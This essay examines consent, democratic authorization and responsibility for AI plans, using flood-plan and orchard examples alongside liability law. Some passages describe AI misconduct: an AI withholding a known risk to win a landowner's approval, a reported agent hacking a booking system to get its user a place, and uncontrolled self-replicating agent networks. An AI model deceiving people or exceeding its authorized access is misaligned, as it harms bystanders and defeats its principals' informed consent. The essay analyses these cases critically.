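In 2006 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that informed consent does not transfer from medicine to engineering projects. A patient who refuses an operation stops it. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that requiring actual consent would give every member of society a veto over actions that expose them to risk. If the town asked each of the 40 households for consent, and each was 99% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is only 67%. With 1,000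 households, it is about 1 in 23,000.

If the households have no veto, Hansson thinks the procedure should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". So either large projects stop, or some people have to live with the effects of a project they refused. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes Hansson's remark in his essay *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025).

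Hansson gives two further reasons. The first is that we often cannot say exactly whom a project will affect. The second is that consent responds to a ready-made proposal, while the people affected may want a say in what gets proposed. A town that can only accept or reject the AI's plan has had no chance to ask for a restored marsh instead of a wall.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius, who examined collective informed consent in 2008, replied to the veto objection in 2009. He thinks people should sometimes have a veto even in collective decisions, and that otherwise their say should depend on how much they have at stake. For example, he finds it implausible that owners could veto the use of land that means nothing to them if other people could survive only by using it. On his view, a family that might lose its home to the flood plan should have more say than one that would save a little on insurance.

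Weighting votes by stakes is fairer than counting them equally, but the 40 households could still lose the vote, and then they would not have consented. Someone also has to measure the stakes. If the town relied on the AI for this, the AI would decide how many votes the opponents of its own plan should get.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a possible future in which people have a veto, because a strong taboo forbids an autonomous artificial general intelligence from affecting anyone who has not consented in advance to the resulting effect. The system may act alone only where it affects nobody else. Otherwise it suggests actions, and a human approves them and takes responsibility. But taking responsibility for an action is not the same as having permission from the people it affects. If the mayor approves the flood plan, people can hold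 the mayor to account, but the 40 households still have not agreed to anything. The taboo also requires consent to effects, and nobody can consent in advance to a specific effect that nobody has foreseen.

### Consent to changing the climate

Häggström thinks the closest comparison to deploying superhuman AI may be geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate to counter climate change. One proposal is to spray sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong (2016) considers three kinds of consent people might give to this.

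Explicit consent is the ordinary kind, in which people say yes. Nobody could get it from everyone alive, let alone from people not yet born. It is also unclear how such consent could be voluntary when nobody can opt out of a change to the atmosphere.

A government could instead infer consent from people's acceptance of another technology that is about as risky. This assumes that we can measure both risks on one scale, but we often do not know the probabilities for geoengineering. Wong adds that whoever claimed to know the right scale could decide for everyone else. Someone who rides a motorcycle has not agreed to an equal risk from a stranger's plan, even if a superhuman AI could predict very well which risks people would accept.

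Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under certain conditions, such as being fully rational. Nobody is actually asked, so it is hard to see how hypothetical consent gives anyone permission. Wong suggests that if the conditions matter because they are fair, we could appeal directly to fairness instead of to consent. People also disagree about what a good life is, so they may not accept the same conditions.

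Wong argues that the choice among the three depends on what sort of political order someone favors, and he does not make that choice himself. People who think citizens should take part directly in decisions will ask for explicit consent, while those who favor representative government may accept less. He notes that in 2009 David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer proposed informed consent as a guideline for geoengineering research, but by 2013 they had replaced it with political legitimacy. In their later view, legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected may decide, provided they respect people's moral rights.

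Wong also distinguishes the legitimacy of a decision from the justification owed to the people it puts at risk. The town council may be entitled to adopt the flood plan and still owe the 40 households an explanation of why the floodwater should go to them.

### Risking everyone's life

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, may be risking the lives of eight billion people by releasing ever more capable models. Unlike the driver, Altman has asked few or none of the people at risk.

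The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. His own is 2%. Häggström warns against applying this number separately to each new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. Yampolskiy's point about eight billion other people also applies, since Aaronson cannot accept a 2% risk on behalf of someone whose limit is zero.

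Häggström agrees with Hansson that the medical notion of informed consent does not fit decisions of this kind. He still thinks AI companies need "democratically legitimate collective consent", partly because their plans would disrupt every sector of the labor market even if nothing went catastrophically wrong. Such consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In 2025 he thought neither condition had been met.

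The point about jobs is weaker than the point about lives, because workers generally have no right to be free of competition. But Häggström could reply that citizens have a right to share in making the rules of their economy. If so, the companies need authorization from the public rather than a waiver from every worker.

Torres (2026) later made a similar demand in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objecting that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Many Americans seem to share the worry. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that between 55% and 77% of adults in five national polls said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. These polls are evidence of what people would decide, but they are not a refusal, because people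 who answer a poll are not exercising a power to stop anything.

### How a vote binds the people who lose it

Speakers at *The 13th biennal collective intentionality conference* (2021) distinguished two ways for a group to consent. In distributed consent, individuals each make their own choices, which are linked. In group consent, the group itself agrees, which it can do only if it is unified enough to act as an agent. A town with a council and voting rules plausibly meets this condition, but humanity does not.

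John Locke argued in 1689 that people who join a political community agree to accept the majority's decisions, even those they oppose, because a community that needed unanimity could hardly ever act. If he is right, the 40 households must accept a flood plan they voted against because they consented to the voting procedure.

But most people never joined their political community in any obvious sense. Locke thought they consent tacitly by living in a country or using its roads. David Hume replied that we might as well say a man carried onto a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. If an AI's plan affected the whole planet, people could not escape it even by moving to another country. MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, accepts that consent makes democratic government legitimate, but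 sees a deep problem in working out what counts as consent when opinions are divided.

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano grounds democratic authority in equality instead. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarizes his view, institutions must treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognize. On this view, the 40 households would be bound because they had the same vote as everyone else, and defying the result would put their own judgment above their neighbors'. This seems a better explanation than Locke's because it doesn't depend on a promise that few people have made. It also limits what the majority may do. If the town sent the water to the same 40 homes every time, their owners could reasonably deny that it was treating them as equals.

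Democratic authorization can therefore permit things that individual consent cannot, but only within the community that votes. If the 40 homes are across a national border, the town's vote gives it no more right to flood them than the landowner has to drain her neighbor's well. Locke held that nobody can give a government more power than they have themselves. None of the voters has a right over a foreigner's home, so they cannot create one by voting, however many of them there are.

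In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and governments. They compare the AI race to a hunt in which everyone would prefer to catch a stag together, but each hunter will chase a hare if they expect the others to desert. Companies and governments might slow down if a witness they all trusted could assure them that their rivals were slowing down too.

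An assembly could provide this assurance without having authority over anyone, but it is harder to see how it could bind the rest of humanity. Even if its members closely resembled the world's population, the people outside it would not have given them any power. States could give the assembly some authority by agreeing by treaty to follow its decisions.

### What voters and representatives must understand

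On one view of elections, voters give their representatives a mandate to carry out a particular policy. What the voters understood then matters a great deal, since a vote for "better flood defenses" is not obviously a vote to flood 40 homes. On another view, which Edmund Burke put to the voters of Bristol in 1774, representatives should use their own judgment on behalf of their constituents, so voters are choosing who will decide. Like a patient who puts a doctor in charge of all treatment, voters need to know what powers they are granting and how to take them back.

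The second view describes most government better, because nobody can know at an election what will come up in the next four years. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) supports a similar standard. It traces political legitimacy to informed consent, but it requires the rules of the game to be evident to everyone, which is much less demanding than requiring everyone to foresee the results. By this standard, an opaque AI that inferred what the public wanted could not simply replace voting, even if its inferences were accurate.

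Citizens also need to be able to change their minds. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) treats the consent of the governed as an ongoing process in which people can respond to what a government does and revoke their consent. The ability to revoke consent makes it safer to grant power without knowing how someone will use it. But it gives no protection against an irreversible plan, so voters have reason to demand more explanation before anyone carries one out.

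Representatives should probably understand more than voters. Dougherty allows people to choose not to learn about a risk they are taking, but a councillor who doesn't read the flood plan is taking a risk with other people's homes. Councillors should find out the main dangers and alternatives, and ask independent engineers to check what the AI tells them. If they don't, they have wronged their constituents, but their decision may still have authority. Legislators regularly pass bills they have not read, and we do not usually consider those laws void.

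The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, for reasons accessible to them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* raises the objection that a superintelligence's reasoning might be too opaque to meet this standard. This is a serious objection to letting an AI govern, but a less serious one to a single plan, because the council can give its own reasons that everyone can follow, such as the system's record and independent test results. However, if a legislature approved every law an AI drafted without being able to judge any of them, it would in effect have handed over its power. Locke thought a legislature had no right to do this, because the people had chosen it to make laws, not to choose other lawmakers.

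A large electorate might judge a plan better than any of its members could. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a common defense of democracy based on Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 1,001 voters who are each right 52% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but this falls to about 10% if each voter is right only 48% of the time.

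We have little reason to think that ordinary voters would do better than chance at judging the engineering of a superhuman AI's flood plan, and their judgments would not be independent if the same persuasive AI had advised them all. But there are also reasons to let people vote that don't depend on the theorem. As the encyclopedia notes, a single patient can veto the advice of many medical experts. The town's residents may likewise be entitled to decide which homes should bear the risk, even if they are poor judges of the engineering.

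### The case against requiring public consent

Public decisions take time, and people who would benefit from a plan may suffer while they wait. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying he would not yet involve representative government in writing the principles for the company's models "because the legislative process is so slow". A country that waits may also fall behind one that doesn't. Hendrix reports that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins".

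Altman has said that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, answers that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Even if Altman is right that the benefits are worth the harm, this shows at most that the public would be wise to agree.

A better objection is that societies have adopted most technologies without a vote. Häggström would not object to a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance that a new model would end civilization, since crossing a street probably carries a greater risk of setting off a global catastrophe. Public consent can therefore be required only above some level of risk. People disagree about what that level is and how large the risk from AI is. Häggström puts the risk from AI in double-digit percentages, but someone who thinks it negligible will see no more need for a vote on AI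 than on most other technologies.

A refusal may not always be decisive either. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue in *Earned Consent* that overriding a refusal of solar geoengineering can be permissible when those refusing are the main contributors to the emissions behind the crisis. This has some appeal, and a farmer whose drainage ditches caused the town's floods might have a weaker complaint about the new defenses. But most people whom advanced AI might endanger did nothing to create the problems it is supposed to solve.

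These objections are strong against a rule that the public must approve every plan, but weaker against letting the public decide what AI companies may build and what their systems may do to people who never agreed to it. Lovely argues that a legitimate process would begin by deciding whether to build artificial general intelligence at all. Anthropic once helped gather the views of about 1,000 Americans on the principles for its model Claude, but Lovely points out that the company kept the power to decide whether and how to use those views. Like the town that could only accept or reject a finished plan, the participants had no say in what they were asked to decide.

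Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* that a company does not gain democratic authority by publishing its principles, however thoughtful, and proposes that the public take part directly in drafting the documents that govern how companies train AI. Legislatures already do something similar for buildings. They set rules on fire and structural safety, and builders then put up thousands of houses without a vote on each one.

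## Who is responsible for effects that nobody foresaw

A builder can follow every safety rule and still crack the walls of the house next door because the ground beneath it was weaker than anyone knew. When we ask who is responsible, we may be asking whether the neighbor has lost the right to complain, whether anyone is to blame, who has to explain what happened and try to put it right, or who has to pay for the damage.

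A person can be responsible in one of these ways without being responsible in the others. If a doctor warns a patient that a lumbar puncture can cause headaches, the patient cannot complain about getting one, but is not to blame for it. A government minister answers to parliament for the mistakes of officials she has never met, and an insurer pays for a fire it did not cause.

### What an authorizer takes on

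Faden and Beauchamp connect authorization to responsibility more strongly than other writers on consent. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, they hold that people who authorize an act assume responsibility for it and give someone else the right to carry it out. If that person acts responsibly and without negligence, the two share responsibility for the consequences or the authorizer bears all of it, depending on the circumstances.

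They do not say which kind of responsibility they mean. Their medical examples best fit responsibility in the sense of losing the right to complain. A patient who autonomously authorized an operation cannot complain to a careful surgeon that it failed, but it would be strange to blame the patient for the failure. Patients mostly risk their own health, so the distinction between losing the right to complain and being to blame rarely matters in medicine. It matters much more when someone authorizes an agent whose acts also affect other people.

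Thomas Hobbes took the idea further in *Leviathan* (1651). He called a person who acts for someone else the actor, and the person who authorizes the actor the author. He thought people create a state by each authorizing a sovereign to act for them. Every subject is then the author of everything the sovereign does, so subjects who complain that the sovereign has injured them are complaining about their own act. Hobbes even held that King David did Uriah no injury by having him killed. Subjects still keep the right to defend their lives, so a condemned man may fight his executioners although he has no complaint against the king.

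Hobbes's subjects give up much more than Faden and Beauchamp's patients. Their agreement binds them even if they did not know what the sovereign would do, agreed out of fear, or are governed badly. But Hobbes also held that people who limit a representative's authority are responsible only for what they commissioned. The landowner gave her AI a boundary and a spending limit, so even Hobbes would not hold her responsible for any digging outside the boundary.

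On Millum and Bromwich's account, people who waive a right can't complain about the act they permitted, but the waiver doesn't make them responsible for its results. Suppose you let a neighbor light a bonfire in your field, and the sparks burn down somebody's barn. You can't complain that the neighbor was in your field. You may be to blame for the barn if you knew that the grass was dry and the wind was strong, but that is because you were careless, not because you consented.

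You would be more responsible if you had paid the neighbor to burn off your stubble, because the neighbor would have been working for you. When the landowner approves the AI's plan, she both lets the AI dig on her land and sets it to work on her behalf. The waiver explains why the digging doesn't wrong her, but whatever she owes other people for setting the AI to work must have some other moral basis.

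Miller and Wertheimer wrote about when researchers may rely on consent, not about who bears the losses afterwards. But their account can naturally be extended so that who bears the losses depends on how the parties treated each other. If the company that runs the AI explained the risks honestly and the landowner could bear them, it seems fair to leave her with the loss. It seems unfair if the company rushed her into a risk that could ruin her. Dougherty draws a similar lesson from the pedestrian's injury at the hazardous waste site.

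### Whether ignorance lets people off

Faden and Beauchamp's view seems to have the awkward result that people have less to answer for when they understand less. Suppose two landowners, Maya and Ruth, receive similar plans from an AI. Maya spends a week studying hers and understands its main risks. Ruth approves hers without opening it. Both plans drain a neighbor's well. If people assume responsibility by authorizing something, and cannot autonomously authorize what they do not substantially understand, then Maya has assumed responsibility for her plan but Ruth has not.

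Faden and Beauchamp can reply that authorizing an act is only one way to become responsible for it. A drunk driver may not understand what is happening when the car hits someone, but we blame the driver for getting behind the wheel drunk. Ruth set a powerful system to work near other people's water without finding out what it would do. We can blame her for that, and she may well be more to blame than Maya.

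If the plan damages Ruth's land, her ignorance may also help her keep her own complaint against the company. This is less awkward, because the point of requiring understanding is to stop people from losing their rights by agreeing to things they do not grasp. The theory does not imply that the same ignorance protects Ruth from her neighbor's complaint, which would be odd. The result looks bad mainly because we use the word "responsibility" both for losing one's own complaint and for being answerable to someone else's.

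The reply works less well for someone who tries hard to understand a superhuman AI's plan and fails. She has not been careless in the way Ruth was, but she knows she does not understand the plan. She may take that chance if only her own land is at risk, but if her neighbor's water is at risk too, she has to answer for going ahead without understanding.

Letting a buyer's ignorance limit the buyer's responsibility would also give a company a reason to explain its AI well, because approval from a confused customer would protect the company less. But customers would then have a reason to stay confused. To avoid this, we would have to ask whether the company failed to explain or the customer failed to listen.

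### Three endings for the estate

The landowner approved the AI's plan after it told her she had a 5% chance of losing up to £200,000. Suppose her wells fill again, but her orchard, worth £150,000, dies. The wetter soil has helped a fungus attack the roots, and nobody, human or AI, knew the fungus existed.

In another version of the story, the AI knew about the fungus. It included the danger to the orchard in its 5% figure but never told her that she might lose the trees.

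In a third version, the orchard survives but a neighbor's well runs dry, which neither she nor the AI expected. In this version the neighbor has a right to the water, though not every legal system gives well owners that right.

None of the writers discussed cases like these, but their accounts seem to imply the following verdicts.

| Account | Nobody knew about the fungus | The AI knew and did not tell her | The neighbor's well runs dry |
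|---|---|---|---|
| Faden and Beauchamp | She has no complaint, and bears responsibility for the loss or shares it | She lacked a material fact, so she keeps her complaint | The neighbor has a complaint, and she must answer for at least part of the damage |
| Hobbes | She is the author of the loss | She is still the author if she gave the AI unlimited authority | She is the author, and the neighbor can complain about her |
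| Millum and Bromwich | She has no complaint, but is not the author of the loss | The AI's silence probably controlled her decision, so her consent is invalid | Her waiver makes no difference to the neighbor, and she answers only on other grounds |
| Miller and Wertheimer | She bears the loss if the company treated her fairly | The company bears the loss because it treated her unfairly | Fairness between her and the company settles only how they split the cost |

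If nobody knew about the fungus, nobody is to blame. The company should find out why the trees died and warn its other customers, whether or not it was at fault. She accepted a possible loss of £200,000 and lost less than that, so it seems fair for her to bear the loss.

If the trees had been worth £500,000, she could rightly say that she never accepted a loss of that size, and the company could rightly reply that the AI gave the best estimate anyone had. But if the AI had presented £200,000 as the most she could lose, the company would be the better candidate to pay for the loss above that, because she relied on its system for the limit.

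If the AI knew about the fungus, the company might argue that she had accepted a 5% chance of losing this much, whatever the cause. But if she had known the trees were in danger, she could have asked the AI to keep the orchard dry. The company also cannot say that she would not have understood the biology, because she only needed to hear that her apple trees might die.

It is harder to say who withheld the information. The AI that asked for her approval had information about the fungus that nobody at the company had. If the company counts as the consent-receiver, it did not withhold anything its staff knew, so on Millum and Bromwich's account her consent might be valid after all. Companies would then benefit from not finding out what information their systems have.

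With human agents, courts generally avoid this result by treating what an agent knows about the job as known to the principal. But here the AI was also working for the landowner, so a careless application of the rule would treat her as knowing what the AI had withheld from her. Courts do not let human agents use the rule against a principal they have deceived, and an AI company should not be able to either. A company that has an AI ask for consent on its behalf should be responsible for what the AI leaves out.

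The dry well is a different problem, because the landowner could never waive her neighbor's rights. Her approval may still make her responsible for what happened. Someone who hires an arsonist is responsible for the fire because they asked for it, even though their request does not make the arson permissible. Unlike the arsonist's client, the landowner did not want or expect the harm, so she is not to blame unless she should have foreseen it. For example, a human hydrologist might have told her that both properties draw on the same aquifer.

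Even if she is blameless, she should see the neighbor, explain what happened, and help get the water running, because the project was for her benefit and the neighbor had no say in it. Faden and Beauchamp's idea that people who authorize something assume responsibility for it is most convincing here, where responsibility means answering for the harm rather than being to blame for it.

### Responsibility without control

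The landowner had little control over what the AI did within her limits. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people cannot fairly be held responsible for a machine's actions without enough control over them. Usually somebody has this control. Owners learn from the operating manual what a machine will do, so they accept responsibility when they switch it on. A candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes.

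Matthias thought that learning machines break this arrangement. He imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer did not program it to gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect that it would. He used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control to be responsible, and thought they would become more common.

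One reply is that people still control whether to use such a machine. Parents who know that a robot learns unpredictable ways of moving can keep it away from small children. Matthias accepts something like this for manufacturers, who might be responsible for selling an adaptive machine without properly advertising its dangers. But this reply has limits, because the landowner can't learn what to guard against from a general warning that an AI may do something unexpected.

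Only some kinds of responsibility require control. We shouldn't blame people for what they could not have prevented, but we can still ask them to explain it or pay for it. Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, though he notes that society often uses taxes and insurance to pay for accidents that were nobody's fault. When an unknown fungus kills an orchard, there is no responsibility gap, because nobody did anything wrong.

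The gap is more troubling when the AI knew about the fungus. We would call it deceit if a human adviser had kept quiet to win approval, but when an AI does this, perhaps no human did anything wrong.

People may also fill the gap by blaming whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

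Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also put off fixing a pipe that had been clogging for weeks. Newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

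Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, but they also criticized Uber's safety procedures. A person in a moral crumple zone can be partly at fault, as she was, and still get far too much of the blame.

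The landowner could end up in the same position, since she is the one who said yes. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people divide fault for harm involving AI. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in two invented cases each and split the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Among the 190 who passed a check on the facts of both cases, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once.

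The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. One juror had originally given 10% to the victim, 40% to the company that deployed the AI, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed, this juror raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but lowered the company's to 30%.

In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of its share moved to the user or the victim. This figure may exaggerate the problem, because everyone's percentage rises if jurors only scale up the remaining shares. But in 27% of the judgments, the user or victim received more than scaling up would give them. The participants answered an online survey individually, and real jurors might decide differently after discussing a case. Still, the result is unfavorable for the landowner. She is both user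 and victim when the orchard dies, so fault that moves from the AI to either role reduces what she can recover.

Despite these findings, we can reasonably hold approvers responsible for how they use their control if they have the time to examine a plan and the power to stop it. But an employee who has to approve 300 AI plans a day can prevent very little, and holding that employee responsible for a disaster would mostly protect whoever designed the job.

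### Using consent to excuse a bad system

A company might ask for approval just so that it can cite that approval later. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) warn against this use of consent in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*. If a doctor has good reason to think an AI tool is faulty, telling the patient and asking for consent does not make it right to use the tool. The hospital must first have enough evidence that the tool is safe, effective and fair, which patients cannot check for themselves.

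Patients can choose whether to use some tools, but others are built into a hospital. For example, a patient can decide whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before making a therapy appointment, but usually cannot opt out of software that warns staff when someone is at high risk of sepsis. Telling patients about the software does not lower the standard it must meet.

Requiring proper testing could be too strict outside medicine. People buy untested gadgets and invest in foolish businesses, and if only the landowner's orchard is at risk, perhaps she may try an AI that nobody has properly tested. But an untested system differs from one that the company has reason to think is faulty. If the company tells her about the fault and she accepts it, she may have no complaint when her trees die, but the company may still be to blame for offering her the system. And if the plan also puts her neighbor's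 well at risk, her willingness to take the risk does not excuse skipping the tests.

Courts and legislatures have also limited how far companies can rely on their users' approval or caution. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defense that users can check the summaries themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's law on liability for defective products, a company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. A box that says "I accept all the risks" would therefore not protect a company from a claim under the directive.

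Users can still receive less compensation if they knew about the risk. The directive allows this when the injured person was partly at fault. English law has a similar rule, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing it is hazardous and another route would avoid the danger. The driver would probably receive less for any injury. If the AI had clearly warned the landowner about the fungus and suggested a safer plan, a court might reduce her compensation too.

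### Liability for what AI agents do

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English law applies to AI. The statement is not binding, but courts will probably consider it. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that developers, deployers or both would be liable for harm an AI causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

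Whether an effect was foreseeable depends largely on how we describe it. Nobody could have foreseen this fungus, but anyone might have foreseen that changing the soil could harm plants. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The explosion that burned him was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns of some kind were foreseeable. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) makes a related proposal about AI, under which liability falls on the people whose decisions shaped an agent's tendencies, and courts assess those decisions at "the appropriate level of generality".

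The description cannot be too general. Everyone can foresee that an AI might do something harmful, and if that were enough to make a harmful act foreseeable, the exception for unforeseeable acts would never apply.

Foreseeability also affects whether people who use AI agents are responsible for what the agents do. Axios reports, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that an Australian asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user had approved the goal but probably never imagined that the agent would hack a system to reach it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence law is hard to apply to users for this reason, but may become easier to apply as the dangers of agents become better known.

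If a human employee had done the AI's job, the fitness club would usually have to pay for the employee's negligence, even if it had supervised the employee well. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce thinks this rule cannot apply to an AI because only a legal person can commit the wrong for which the employer would be liable. But some duties remain with whoever holds them, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital that used AI would probably be liable for breaching that duty even if it had not been negligent in using the AI.

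The landowner would also have to prove that the AI's work caused her loss. The taskforce warns of possible "liability gaps" where an autonomous system's decisions make this hard to prove, according to the Law Gazette. She can show that her trees died after the water rose, but she may need an expert to establish that the water killed them.

In the European Union, her position would be somewhat different. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. But the product liability directive covers software, and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If a defect is likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove, the court must presume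 the defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The same rule applies to whether the defect caused the damage.

Even under the directive, the landowner might have to pay for damage caused by an unknown fungus. Manufacturers can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect, although member states can remove this defense in some circumstances. A company could hardly use it if its own AI already had information about the danger. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes. If the landowner sells every apple, the orchard isn't covered, but it might be if she keeps some for her family.

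American politicians disagree about whether companies should pay for harm when they have taken reasonable care. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new safety rules. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that existing law may leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they were careful.

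One argument against making people pay for harm they could not have prevented is that it deters nothing. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes this point about the people behind AI agents and proposes that they deploy capable agents through limited-liability entities called A-corps. But liability can affect how often people use a dangerous system as well as how carefully. A company that has to pay for every drained well may not offer groundwater plans in places where many families share an aquifer. The neighbor also needs water, whether or not making someone pay for it deters anyone. If an A-corp had few assets, its limited liability could leave the neighbor with nothing, though *How to Count AIs* acknowledges that the A-corp's owners might have to pay more.

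*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to sort AI systems, like dogs, by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held accountable for them. The researchers compare an AI that controls a car to a pit bull, which is dangerous but has an owner who can pay. The landowner's AI probably belongs in the same group. Their "wolves" are dangerous systems outside anyone's control, such as a network of agents that earns its own money and creates new agents. If such a network drained the well, the neighbor might have nobody to sue.

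The European directive lets member states use compensation schemes when nobody is liable for damage from a defective product, or when those liable cannot pay. It says taxpayers should preferably not fund these schemes. AI companies could pay into a similar fund according to how risky their systems are, and the neighbor could then get a new well without first proving that anyone was to blame.
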